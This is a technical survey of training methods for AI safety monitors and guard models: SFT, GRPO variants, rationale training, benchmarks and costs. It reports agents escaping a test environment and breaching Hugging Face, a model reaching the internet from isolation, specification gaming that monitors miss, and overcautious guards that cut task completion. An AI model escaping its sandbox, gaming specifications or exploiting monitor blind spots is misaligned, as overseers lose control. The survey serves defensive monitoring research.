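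The prompt mattered little on BashBench, where the minimal prompt was already nearly perfect, but it mattered a great deal on RogueEval, where agents tamper with the code that runs or oversees a model. SFT gave no measurable improvement once the monitor had a good prompt. With all environments pooled, SFT scored 0.907 (95% confidence interval 0.897 to 0.916), and the best of the 15 prompts had an almost identical interval.

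This comparison is fairer than most, but it used little SFT. The best version came after only 20 updates, or about 640 transcripts, at a very low learning rate. The training targets were always 1 for a harmless transcript and 10 for a bad one. At the highest learning rate, about 87% of the monitor's scores on validation transcripts were one of these two values, which destroyed the ranking that the metric depends on. Storf and colleagues therefore treat the SFT result as a lower bound and suggest softer targets as one way to avoid this problem.

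Large models are also the least likely to need SFT, because they can already follow a detailed prompt and recognise most of the misbehaviour. Martin and Roger's 8-billion-parameter monitor had more to learn and improved even after training on a related task. Nobody has yet run Storf and colleagues' comparison on a model of that size. Doing so would tell us more about small monitors than further work on Kimi would.

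### Training on one kind of misbehaviour and testing on another

Yang and colleagues trained a small model, but compared it with a weaker prompt. They built a training set of 153,581 examples of misbehaviour that is fairly easy to produce, such as insecure code and sycophantic answers, along with harmless examples. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct with LoRA on the full set and, separately, on each of several parts of it. They chose specification gaming as the unseen category because it is less obvious and harder to collect.

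Training on unsafe code cut the monitor's miss rate for unsafe code from 59% to 0%, with a false-positive rate of only 3%. But it raised the miss rate for specification gaming in code from 49% to 86%, and training on all 153,581 examples still left the monitor missing 70% of these cases. Training on sycophancy in question answering reduced misses in almost every category, but with false-positive rates between 64% and 93%, which would make the monitor useless.

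Yang and colleagues interpret these results as a failure to generalise, but a changed threshold could also produce them. A monitor that flags less readily after training will miss more of everything it wasn't trained on, even if it is no worse at telling bad cases from harmless ones. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B and report both error rates for it, so this explanation can be checked. The table below shows the results for specification gaming in code, and its last column uses the same rough AUC estimate as before.

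| Qwen3-8B trained on | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3% | 46.6% | 0.57 |
| Unsafe code | 89.9% | 1.0% | 0.77 |
| Harmful answers to questions | 44.3% | 19.1% | 0.76 |
| Sycophantic answers to questions | 15.2% | 79.0% | 0.56 |
| Everything | 77.9% | 0.7% | 0.88 |

The untrained model was barely better than chance, flagging 57% of the specification gaming and 47% of the harmless code. After training on all the data, it flagged only 22% of the gaming but almost none of the harmless code. Its estimated AUC rose sharply, so by that measure it became better at recognising specification gaming, although it missed nearly twice as much of it.

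The estimate assumes normal curves, an assumption that is shaky at such low false-positive rates. A simpler argument avoids it. Suppose an operator kept the fully trained monitor's alarms and also flagged, at random, 46% of the answers it passed. The false-positive rate would then match the untrained model's, and the catch rate would be about 58%, slightly above the untrained model's 57%. So even with this crude way of lowering its threshold, the trained monitor is about as good as the untrained one, and flagging by suspicion score should do better than flagging at random.

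For the monitor trained only on unsafe code, the same argument gives a catch rate of about 52%, below the untrained model's 57%, so this monitor may have become worse at recognising gaming. The results of sycophancy training for the 8-billion-parameter model are mixed. On unsafe code, false alarms rose from 40% to 76% and the estimated AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.73, so the monitor became both quicker to flag code and less accurate. But on specification gaming in question answering, misses fell from 37% to 12% while false alarms rose only from 13% to 21%. The training seems to have carried over better to other question answering than to code.

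A shift in the threshold probably also explains much of the reported failure on the 4-billion-parameter model, since training on everything lowered its false alarms overall. It also makes Martin and Roger's cross-domain gains easier to reconcile with these results, because they measured AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

These misses can still cause harm. An operator who installed the fully trained 8-billion-parameter monitor with its default yes-or-no verdict would miss 78% of specification gaming in code. The operator would get little warning from tests on familiar misbehaviour, because the monitor missed only 0.4% of unsafe code. The operator can't set a separate threshold for an attack type that nobody has thought of, but can lower the threshold for everything, and false-positive rates under 1% on code leave room to do so. This requires a graded score, and the monitors in Yang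 and colleagues' experiment returned only a verdict.

The shift may have occurred because the prompt didn't define "misbehaviour". That left the training examples to define it, and a monitor trained on thousands of security holes could learn to classify code without one as fine. Training with a written definition that varies between examples might prevent this, much as varied instructions reduced sticking in Martin and Roger's experiments. Yang and colleagues also used a single learning rate and one pass through the data. SFT was so sensitive to the learning rate in both Martin and Roger's and Storf and colleagues' experiments that a different rate could have changed the size of the effect.

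### Guard models on public and newly written prompts

Guard models are small classifiers that companies train to detect harmful requests in chats. They let us test trained monitors that others have built and released, although judging a request is simpler than judging an agent's transcript. Most makers use supervised training, and some add RL. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones that he wrote.

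All ten models did worse on the new prompts than on the public ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it dropped 57.2 percentage points, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points. Young suggests that the public prompts had leaked into the models' training data, so that high scores on them partly reflect memorization.

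The gap between a guard's scores on the public and new prompts is a poor measure of generalisation, because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. Roughly 40% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that passed every prompt would score about 40% on the public set and 7% on the new one, while a guard that flagged every prompt would score about 60% and 93%. The first would seem to generalise very badly and the second very well. Granite-Guardian's small gap could therefore come partly from a tendency to flag prompts. Young also found that this model sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it, so choosing it for its small gap alone would be risky.

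But the mix of prompts can't explain Qwen3Guard's fall. It caught at least 84% of the harmful public prompts, even if all its errors on that set were misses. On the new set, it got only 49 prompts right, so it caught at most 36% of the harmful ones. Its catch rate therefore fell by at least 47 points.

It's less clear why accuracy fell. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as research or business, which may have made them harder than the public ones. To separate difficulty from leakage, an experimenter could write new prompts in the same style as the public ones and see whether accuracy still drops. Young also didn't test a general-purpose model with written instructions. Its accuracy might have dropped just as far, so the result is more a warning about public benchmarks than evidence against supervised training.

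With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, which is much smaller than Qwen3Guard's drop but larger than Granite-Guardian's gap. Several categories have only ten new prompts, so a single prompt changes the category's score by 10 points. Young's counts for each source add up to 1,545 prompts rather than the stated 1,445, which leaves some doubt about the exact make-up of the public set.

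### What developers run

Companies that run agents at scale often use general-purpose models as reviewers. Anthropic's auto mode gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a long list of rules. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), OpenAI built the monitor for its internal coding agents on GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor examines the agent's tool use and reasoning after each session and sends suspicious cases to people.

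In October 2026 OpenAI described a larger system with four layers, as NDTV Profit reports:

1. Activation probes, which are lightweight classifiers that read a model's internal activity, flag anything that might be a concern. A random 5% of the activity they pass goes on to the next layer anyway, as a check on what they miss.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
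3. An investigating agent examines flagged cases in context, and can write and run code to test the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records, and decides whether to alert a person.

OpenAI skips the probes for its most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents so that the reviewer model receives all of that traffic. Because developers usually train activation probes on labelled examples, the system probably combines supervised training with general-purpose reviewers. NDTV Profit does not report whether OpenAI also trained the reviewer model for this task.

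OpenAI replayed the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had strengthened the system after the incident and knew what to look for, so the replay isn't a test on a held-out attack. A live case in September is better evidence. A model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. Neither case separates the reviewer model's contribution from that of the other layers.

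A prompted reviewer needs no labelled transcripts, which are scarce for new kinds of misbehaviour. When an incident reveals a new kind of problem, a company can add a rule the same day. A trained monitor would need new examples and another round of training, and it might not respond to an edited prompt if training had fixed its behaviour. The company can also move its instructions to a newer model as soon as one is available. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own large models, so they pay less for each check than an outside customer would.

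These are reasons of convenience, and they would hold even if a trained monitor were more accurate. A company's use of a prompted reviewer doesn't show whether it ever ran a trained one on the same transcripts. It is even weaker evidence for a developer who can run only a 4-billion-parameter model, because a model of that size may not be able to follow a list of rules that Claude Sonnet 4.6 follows well.

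## Guard models trained in stages

Developers often train small guard models in stages, first with supervised training and then with RL or a related method. To find out what a stage contributes, they run an ablation, which means retraining the model without that stage and comparing the scores.

An ablation of the RL stage measures how much RL added to one recipe, but not whether more SFT would have added as much. Suppose a guard reaches 80% accuracy after SFT and 82% after SFT and RL. The RL stage also brought more training steps, often new labelled examples, and another chance to pick the best checkpoint. More SFT with the same extras might have added two points as well. Including this SFT control can change the conclusion. In Canale's experiment, a second supervised epoch improved performance on held-out attacks more than any of the GRPO runs did.

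### Three recipes for agent guards

Three projects trained guards for tool-using agents with different combinations of stages. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used SFT and then GRPO. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard called TS-Guard with GRPO alone. *AgentDoG 1.5* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) presents a family of guards whose safe-or-unsafe verdicts come from SFT alone.

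| | StepGuard | TS-Guard | AgentDoG 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3.5 (0.8B, 2B, 4B) and Llama-3.1-8B |
| Supervised examples | 3,000, with written reasons | None | About 1,000, with written reasons |
| RL examples | 4,000 new ones | 2,193 | None for the verdict |
| Reward | Verdict and type of risk | Verdict, harmfulness of the request, link to an attack | n/a |

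Two public test sets allow a rough comparison. R-Judge is a collection of agent records from other researchers. ATBench contains 1,000 agent trajectories built around a list of risk types. StepGuard and AgentDoG 1.5 were trained on data generated from closely related lists, so ATBench is closer to their training data than R-Judge is. TS-Guard was trained only on single tool calls, not whole trajectories. The table gives accuracy before and after training. The TS-Guard figures come from Zheng and colleagues' tests.

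| Guard | Training | R-Judge | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard, 4B | SFT, then GRPO | 70.0% → 89.2% | 57.0% → 71.2% |
| TS-Guard, 7B | GRPO | 62.2% → 78.6% | 56.4% → 56.6% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 0.8B | SFT | 33.7% → 75.7% | 48.6% → 60.3% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 2B | SFT | 54.1% → 71.5% | 59.1% → 69.0% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B | SFT | 81.0% → 92.2% | 45.9% → 72.4% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 8B | SFT | 53.7% → 75.5% | 45.3% → 70.9% |

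A guard with only supervised training reached about the same accuracy as one that also had RL, which is a good reason to try SFT first. The table doesn't show which method is better, though, because the base models, training data and test conditions all differ. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 65.9% on ATBench in Zheng and colleagues' tests and 73.7% in *AgentDoG 1.5*. That gap of nearly eight points is about three times the 2.5 points that the RL stage added in StepGuard's main ablation.

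Some of the largest improvements also came partly from SFT teaching small models to answer in the required format, as well as to recognise misbehaviour. The untrained 0.8-billion-parameter model scored 33.7% on R-Judge, which is worse than guessing. *AgentDoG 1.5* omits the two smallest untrained models from another comparison because too few of their answers were readable.

### How AgentDoG 1.5 chose its examples

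The developers selected the 1,000 supervised examples from a larger pool. To build the pool, they generated trajectories with a known risk and had GPT-5.4 write a reasoned judgement for each. They then estimated which examples would help most using influence functions, which predict how training on one example will change a model's behaviour.

For a small set of target cases, they wrote one response that identified the risk and another that missed it. From these pairs they computed the direction in which the weights should move to make the better response more likely, written $g_{\text{guard}}$. Each training example $z$ has its own gradient $g_z$, and its score is the dot product

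$$s(z) = g_z^{\top} g_{\text{guard}}$$

A high score means training on the example should help the model recognise risks like those in the target cases. The method therefore depends heavily on the choice of targets. An example of an attack unlike any target case could get a low score and be dropped from the training set, even though the guard might need it to recognise an unfamiliar attack.

The developers used RL only for a separate model that diagnoses unsafe trajectories by labelling the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the resulting harm. The reward has one part for each label, and GDPO, a variant of GRPO, normalises each part separately before adding them up. This gives correct answers a larger reward on labels the model rarely gets right. For example, if one rollout in eight names the right failure and four in eight name the right harm, a correct failure label gets +2.65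 and a correct harm label gets +1, before weighting.

The 4-billion-parameter version averaged 55.2% accuracy over the three labels, compared with 5.9% for the untrained base and 25.8% for GPT-5.4. *AgentDoG 1.5* gives no score for this model after SFT alone, so RL's share of the improvement is unknown. Training on more detailed labels can evidently also improve safe-or-unsafe verdicts, whatever the training method. A variant trained on both tasks at once reached 78.4% on ATBench's safe-or-unsafe question, six points above the separate judge, though it did slightly worse on R-Judge.

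### Matched trajectories and an overcautious guard

A guard can learn to flag anything suspicious in a transcript, even when the agent handled it well. In one of StepGuard's test cases, a user asks an agent to read a tweet that contains an order to block several shopping and payment sites on the company's network. The agent should read the tweet and ignore the order. If it creates the block, it has misbehaved, but the transcript contains the same hostile text in both cases.

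StepGuard's training data makes this shortcut fail. Zheng and colleagues generated an unsafe trajectory with one critical decision, kept everything before that decision, and generated two safe endings, one where the agent refuses and one where it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. They also generated a harmless trajectory with the same tools, so that the presence of a sensitive tool doesn't reliably indicate danger either. With the number of examples held constant, adding these harmless trajectories raised F1 from 69.2% to 75.2% on a test set of explicitly harmful tasks.

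After SFT, the guard caught 91.1% of unsafe cases but still flagged 30.7% of safe ones. Zheng and colleagues designed their version of GRPO to correct this overcaution.

### Balance-GRPO step by step

Balance-GRPO gives larger updates to whichever class the guard currently gets wrong more often. StepGuard's reward is 0.5 for the right verdict plus another 0.5 for also naming the right type of risk. Balance-GRPO takes each rollout's normalised reward from GRPO, called its advantage $A$, and multiplies it by two weights:

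$$A' = c\,\omega\,A$$

The weight $c$ corrects for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe cases in a batch. In a batch of 64 with 24 safe and 40 unsafe cases, each safe case gets a weight of 64/48, or about 1.33, and each unsafe case gets 64/80, or 0.8. The two classes then have the same total weight.

The weight $\omega$ depends on accuracy. Let $\Delta$ be the guard's accuracy on safe cases minus its accuracy on unsafe ones. If the developer wants the two to be equal, then

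$$\omega_{\text{safe}} = 1 + \lambda \max(-\Delta, 0) \qquad \omega_{\text{unsafe}} = 1 + \lambda \max(\Delta, 0)$$

Zheng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2, ignored gaps of up to 0.02, and kept the weights between 0.75 and 1.5.

Suppose a batch has equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, and the guard classifies 70% of the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones correctly. Then $\Delta$ is −0.2, so $\omega$ is 1.4 for safe cases and 1 for unsafe ones. If three of eight rollouts on a safe case earn the full reward and the other five earn nothing, ordinary GRPO gives the right rollouts an advantage of +1.29 and the wrong ones −0.77. Balance-GRPO changes these to +1.81 and −1.08. For an unsafe case with the same split, the advantages don't change. Once accuracy reaches, say, 85% on safe cases and 86% on unsafe ones, the gap is small enough to ignore and training continues as ordinary GRPO.

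Balance-GRPO applies these weights after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the division can't cancel them, though it can cancel a larger penalty. In the example, a mistake on a safe case counts 1.4 times as much as one on an unsafe case, so flagging becomes the better choice when the chance of misbehaviour is above about 58%, rather than 50%.

Equal accuracy on both classes is a strange target for a monitor of rare misbehaviour. If 1 action in 1,000 is unsafe and a guard is right 85% of the time on each class, more than 99% of its alarms would be false. The developer can set a different target in the formula by measuring $\Delta$ from a chosen accuracy gap instead of from zero. An operator with mostly harmless traffic would want a gap that strongly favours accuracy on safe cases.

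### What the RL stage added to StepGuard

Zheng and colleagues compared the guard after SFT with four versions that had gone through RL: ordinary GRPO, GRPO with 70% safe cases, GRPO with fixed weights of 1.5 for safe cases and 0.5 for unsafe ones, and Balance-GRPO. The last column gives a rough AUC, estimated as in the earlier sections.

| Training | Unsafe cases caught | Safe cases flagged | Accuracy | Estimated AUC |
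|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 91.1% | 30.7% | 79.7% | 0.90 |
| SFT, GRPO | 88.3% | 24.7% | 81.5% | 0.91 |
| SFT, GRPO with more safe cases | 76.2% | 15.5% | 81.4% | 0.89 |
| SFT, GRPO with fixed weights | 77.5% | 14.6% | 81.8% | 0.90 |
| SFT, Balance-GRPO | 86.4% | 21.6% | 82.2% | 0.91 |

The estimated AUC hardly changes from row to row. On these benchmarks, RL seems mainly to have moved the guard's threshold, and the four versions differ in how far they moved it. By the same estimate, the SFT guard would match the best RL result, at about 82.3% accuracy, if its developers raised its threshold until it did equally well on both classes.

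StepGuard writes a short analysis and then a one-word verdict, so it doesn't output a graded score whose threshold the developer could raise. The developer would have to create one, such as the share of "unsafe" verdicts among several sampled analyses, and each check would then take more compute. RL trains the guard to apply the better threshold in a single answer. This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that the guard has become better at recognising misbehaviour.

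RL contributed more in a test on unfamiliar data. After training, Zheng and colleagues took 100 agent traces from an NVIDIA dataset and checked each by hand. Half contained unsafe behaviour. Of the 50 safe traces, 25 contained an attack that the agent had not carried out. The counts below are calculated from the accuracy and F1 they report.

| Training | Unsafe traces caught, of 50 | Safe traces flagged, of 50 | Estimated AUC |
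|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 42 | 25 | 0.76 |
| SFT, GRPO | 41 | 16 | 0.84 |
| SFT, Balance-GRPO | 44 | 12 | 0.91 |

Here Balance-GRPO caught more and flagged less, so a change of threshold can't explain the result. The 15-point accuracy gap between SFT and Balance-GRPO is probably too large to come from the choice of traces alone, but the seven-point gap between the two RL versions could easily be chance. This is some of the best evidence that an RL stage can help a guard on unfamiliar data, though Canale's held-out experiment found the opposite.

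However, it doesn't show that RL was the cause, because the SFT guard had trained on 3,000 labelled examples and the RL guards on 7,000. Zheng and colleagues didn't test a guard trained on all 7,000 with SFT. The choice of examples also mattered in another experiment. StepGuard did poorly on agents carrying out openly harmful requests, so Zheng and colleagues added 1,000 examples of harmful intent to the RL data. Accuracy on that test set rose by 8.3 points, far more than the 2.5 points that Balance-GRPO added over SFT in the main ablation.

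The guard's effect on a working agent is a more practical measure. Zheng and colleagues tested each guard with an agent on AgentDojo, which tests resistance to injected instructions, and AgentDyn, which sets longer and less predictable tasks. The guard checked every tool call, and the agent had to reconsider any call the guard flagged. Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of ordinary tasks completed.

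| Guard | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1%, 89.7% | 21.2%, 73.3% |
| Prompted Qwen3-4B | 12.3%, 93.0% | 15.7%, 70.0% |
| StepGuard with ordinary GRPO | 0.9%, 85.3% | 9.0%, 60.0% |
| StepGuard with Balance-GRPO | 1.2%, 90.7% | 9.3%, 66.7% |

Correcting the overcaution raised the agent's task completion rate by 5 to 7 percentage points and the attack success rate by 0.3 points. Most operators would accept that trade-off. The trained guard also stopped far more attacks than the prompted one. But the comparison doesn't include SFT alone, so it shows the benefit of balancing GRPO but not of GRPO itself.

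StepGuard did less well on AgentHarm, where the harmful requests come from the user. It reduced the agent's score on malicious tasks from 22.8 to 3.4, but also reduced completion of harmless tasks from 70.9% to 52.8%. A prompted Qwen3-4B lowered completion by only 3.6 points, but reduced the malicious score only to 14.0.

### RL without a supervised stage

Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard with GRPO, starting directly from the chat model. TS-Guard takes the user's request, the history and the next tool call as input, and outputs a brief analysis and three judgements: whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack, and whether the call is safe, potentially unsafe or clearly unsafe. The reward starts at 1 and drops by 1/3 for each wrong judgement.

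This reward is harder to earn in full by guessing. A monitor that guesses on all three of TS-Guard's questions gets full reward only one time in twelve, compared with half the time for one that guesses between two verdicts. Mou and colleagues found that the three-part reward gave a higher F1 and fewer false alarms than rewarding the safety rating alone.

The training data came from AgentAlign, a set of harmful and harmless requests, and from three domains of ASB, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The other seven ASB domains served as a test similar to the training data. AgentHarm and AgentDojo are separate from these sources, though they contain the same broad kinds of attack.

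| Test set | Prompted Qwen2.5-7B | TS-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| ASB, other domains | 52.1% | 95.0% |
| AgentHarm | 68.0% | 84.8% |
| AgentDojo | 44.0% | 91.7% |

These large gains are measured against a prompted baseline that was much weaker than it needed to be. On AgentDojo, the untrained model caught 99% of unsafe calls but also flagged about 78% of safe ones. Mou and colleagues had asked it for a three-level rating and counted the middle level as an alarm. Zheng and colleagues later tested the same model on the same 1,220 calls with a prompt that asked only for "safe" or "unsafe" and explained how to decide. Its accuracy was 83.0%, which together with its F1 implies that it caught about 61% of unsafe calls and flagged about 8% of safe ones.

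The better prompt therefore closes most of the gap in accuracy, but a real difference remains. TS-Guard caught 89% of unsafe calls while flagging about 7% of safe ones. RL raised the catch rate from 61% to 89% at nearly the same false-positive rate, a large improvement on a source absent from the training data. This increase is a more useful figure than the 48-point rise in accuracy.

The three-level rating also lets an operator choose which ratings trigger an alarm. If only "clearly unsafe" does, TS-Guard's catch rate on AgentDojo falls to 53%, but it flags under 1% of safe calls. Few of the trained guards discussed here offer more than one threshold.

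Mou and colleagues also compared RL alone, SFT alone and SFT followed by RL, and report that RL alone generalised best to varied agent trajectories. They suggest that SFT made the model's answers too uniform, which left RL with fewer differences between answers to learn from. In support, they found that the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 0.74 to 0.61 after SFT. Counting the groups that contained both right and wrong rollouts in each run would test the explanation more directly.

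Martin and Roger found the reverse, that SFT followed by RL did best. The type of SFT may explain the difference. They trained on single-token labels, which set no target for the written reasoning and so may have left it more varied. Training on written answers pushes the model towards one style, which could leave less variety for RL. But the two experiments also used different models, data and RL algorithms, so this explanation still needs testing. For now, a developer can't assume that SFT before RL helps.

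The advantage of RL alone also has limits. When Zheng and colleagues gave TS-Guard whole trajectories, it scored 16 points higher than its untrained base model on R-Judge but almost no higher on ATBench, which covers more kinds of risk. On the 100 NVIDIA traces, it got 56% right, compared with 67% for StepGuard after SFT alone. StepGuard had trained on whole trajectories, unlike TS-Guard, which partly explains the gap.

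### Supervised training on unseen sources of risk

SFT can generalise to new attacks when the training data is varied enough. Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard with SFT alone on examples of two risk sources, malicious user requests and instructions hidden in material the agent reads. They then tested it on the other six sources in ATBench, which include misleading tool descriptions and corrupted tool output. They also trained a third model on all eight sources, with the same total number of examples.

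| Model | Accuracy on the two trained sources | Accuracy on the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen3-4B | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| SFT on two sources | 76.3% | 74.9% |
| SFT on all eight | 82.2% | 76.8% |

Training on two sources of risk achieved almost all of the improvement on the other six. SFT generalised much better here than in AutoMonitor-Bench, where training on other kinds of misbehaviour left a small monitor missing most specification gaming. One likely reason is that StepGuard's targets explain why an action is unsafe, and much of that explanation applies whatever the source of the risk. For example, sending private files to a stranger does the same harm whether the instruction came from a web page or a tool description.

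The test is also milder than one on a new kind of misbehaviour, because the six sources are different routes by which a risk reaches the agent, and the harmful actions at the end may resemble those in training. Zheng and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with RL, although they had the data and code. Running GRPO on the same two sources and testing on the other six would have compared the methods where Canale found RL weakest.

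AgentDoG 1.5's results on two new agent platforms provide less evidence of generalisation, because the developers trained the model further on trajectories in each platform's format before testing it. Its 4-billion-parameter version scored 80.0% on trajectories from the coding agent Codex and 84.0% on trajectories from OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

### Written reasons in chat guards

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran an ablation on chat guards to separate the effect of labels from that of written reasoning. They trained some versions of Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on labels alone. They trained others on about 127,000 examples for which GPT-4o had been given the correct label and had written reasoning that leads to it.

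The last stage used DPO on hard cases. Liu and colleagues had the trained guard answer each case several times and kept the cases it got right only some of the time. For each one, they paired a right answer with a wrong one, giving slightly more weight to cases the guard usually got wrong. To find more varied cases, they also collected answers from three other guards trained on parts of the data. The table gives average F1 over three tasks: spotting harmful requests, spotting harmful replies and recognising refusals.

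| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from one dataset | 74.3% | 73.6% | 78.9% |
| Labels from all four datasets | 74.7% | 72.7% | 67.5% |
| Rationale SFT | 81.0% | 81.9% | 83.3% |
| Rationale SFT, then DPO on its own hard cases | 81.5% | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| Rationale SFT, then DPO on pooled hard cases | 82.0% | 82.6% | 84.0% |

Liu and colleagues report that rationale SFT added 6.30 points on the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with label training on the same data. The gain may be 8.7 points, because their scores for the label-trained model on the three tasks average 72.3%, not the 74.7% in their table. F1 rose by 18 points on refusals and 8 on harmful requests, but by only half a point on harmful replies.

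At 8 billion parameters, the same comparison gives a gain of 16 points, mostly because the label-trained model was weak. That model was trained on four sets of labels and did much worse than one trained on a single set, mainly because its F1 on refusals was 57% instead of 88%. Something probably went wrong in that run, such as inconsistent labels between the datasets or a poor learning rate. Rationale SFT beat the better label-trained model by 4.5 points.

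DPO added between 0.7 and 1.0 points. This stage uses the model's own mistakes, though it isn't RL in the sense used here. Liu and colleagues kept the SFT loss alongside the DPO loss to stop the model from degrading, so part of the small improvement could come from further SFT. On the 1-billion-parameter model, F1 on harmful requests fell by 1.4 points while F1 on refusals rose by 3.

Errors in the benchmarks matter more than these differences. Three annotators reviewed cases in which GuardReasoner disagreed with the published label, and they could see its explanations. After they corrected the labels, the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 on harmful requests rose from 81.1% to 89.9%. Some published labels are evidently wrong, but a review limited to one model's apparent errors can only raise that model's score. The explanations may also have swayed the annotators.

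The evidence that reasoning helps on unfamiliar chats is weak. Liu and colleagues argue that a guard that reasons can recognise kinds of harm outside any fixed list, and they give an example. They also report benchmark scores for WildGuard, an earlier guard with 7 billion parameters that trained on only one of GuardReasoner's four datasets. The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner beat WildGuard on all six tests that come from GuardReasoner's own training sources, and on a seventh from the makers of one of those sources. On the six tests from other sources, GuardReasoner tied once and lost five times, though mostly by a point or less.

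This pattern suggests that wider training data produced much of GuardReasoner's lead. The two guards have different base models, so the check isn't decisive. A decisive test would compare label-trained and reasoning versions of the same model, scoring each separately on familiar and unfamiliar sources.

### An experiment that would separate the stages

StepGuard would be a good starting point for a controlled test, because its supervised checkpoint already exists and the remaining training is short. An experimenter could train four copies of that checkpoint. Three would train on the same 4,000 new examples: one with GRPO, one with SFT on a stronger model's reasons, and one with SFT on the guard's own correct answers. The fourth would train for more epochs on the original 3,000 examples. If the GRPO copy still performed best, neither the extra data nor the extra training could explain its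 lead.

Each version of a guard needs several training runs. Zheng and colleagues tested their finished guard three times, and its scores varied by less than 0.6 points, but they didn't train it again with another random seed. Training runs may vary more than this, judging from their tables. GRPO with 70% safe cases reached 81.4% accuracy in one table, while GRPO with 75% safe cases reached 84.0% in another. If both tables use the same benchmarks, a 5-point change in the share of safe cases changed accuracy by more than the whole RL stage did.

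An experimenter should also compare the guards at the same false-positive rate, since a change of threshold alone could explain the gains in StepGuard's main ablation. The test set must be large, because reliably distinguishing 82% accuracy from 80% takes roughly 6,000 cases, or fewer if the analysis compares the guards case by case. StepGuard's two training stages took about two hours in total on four graphics processors, so most research groups could easily repeat them with five seeds.

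## How much labelled data and computation each method needs

Zheng and colleagues report that StepGuard's RL stage used more labelled examples than its supervised stage and more computing time, about 6 GPU-hours against 2. A method can need fewer labels and still take more computation to train or run, so calling it "data-efficient" means little unless we know whether it reduces labels, training computation or computation at run time.

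### Where the costs fall

| Cost | Prompting | Label SFT | Rationale SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases for training | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled cases for choosing a prompt, settings or stopping point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning written by a teacher | None | None | Yes | Only for some warm starts |
| Rollouts during training | None | None | None | Several per case |
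| Tokens written per check | One, or a page of reasoning | Usually one | Tens to hundreds | Usually tens to hundreds |

Expert labels are slow to produce. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta gets them for judging whether posts and accounts break its rules. Policy writers label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Many labels need several rounds of correction. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand takes several months and raises the labelling bill at least tenfold. Labels are much cheaper when a program can check what an agent did, as in ControlArena. Martin and Roger's self-labelling and neighbouring-task data can also reduce the number of labels needed.

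A prompted monitor also needs labelled data, because somebody has to choose the prompt. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, to check solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Its F1 was 40%, 51% or 65%, depending on which of three prompts they used. A small labelled set is enough to detect differences that large, but it can easily miss small improvements, because an accuracy of 80% measured on 200 cases has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points.

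Testing for rare false alarms takes even more labels. If a monitor raises no alarm on 3,000 harmless transcripts, its actual false-positive rate could still be about 0.1%. A developer who trains on 1,000 transcripts may therefore need several times as many for testing, whichever method they choose.

Rationale SFT can waste labels when the teacher gets a case wrong. *MobileGrail* (2026) describes guards with about 2 billion parameters for agents that operate phone apps. For SFT, the developers discarded every step where the teacher's verdict conflicted with the label, but they could keep those steps for RL, which needs only the label. Some of those steps are probably the hard cases a guard most needs to learn, though others may be mislabelled.

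### How many written reasons a chat guard needs

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recognise harmful chats using WildGuardMix, a public set of labelled prompts and replies. One version learned only the verdicts. The other also learned from reasons written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that was given each chat with its correct labels. Sreedhar and colleagues filtered out reasons that were repetitive or rambling, or that mentioned the labels.

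They tested the guards on ordinary safety benchmarks and on custom policies, whose rules differ from those in training. For example, a custom policy might allow slurs in a game. The table gives average F1.

| Training | Examples | Safety benchmarks | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted) | 0 | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Verdicts only | Full set | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| Reasons and verdicts | Full set | 84.1% | 87.8% |
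| Reasons and verdicts | 5,000 | 84.2% | 87.1% |
| Reasons and verdicts | 500 | 82.8% | 86.4% |
| One-sentence reasons | Full set | 84.1% | 85.4% |
| Half with reasons, tested without | Full set | 84.7% | 85.5% |
| Half with reasons, tested with | Full set | 84.6% | 86.8% |

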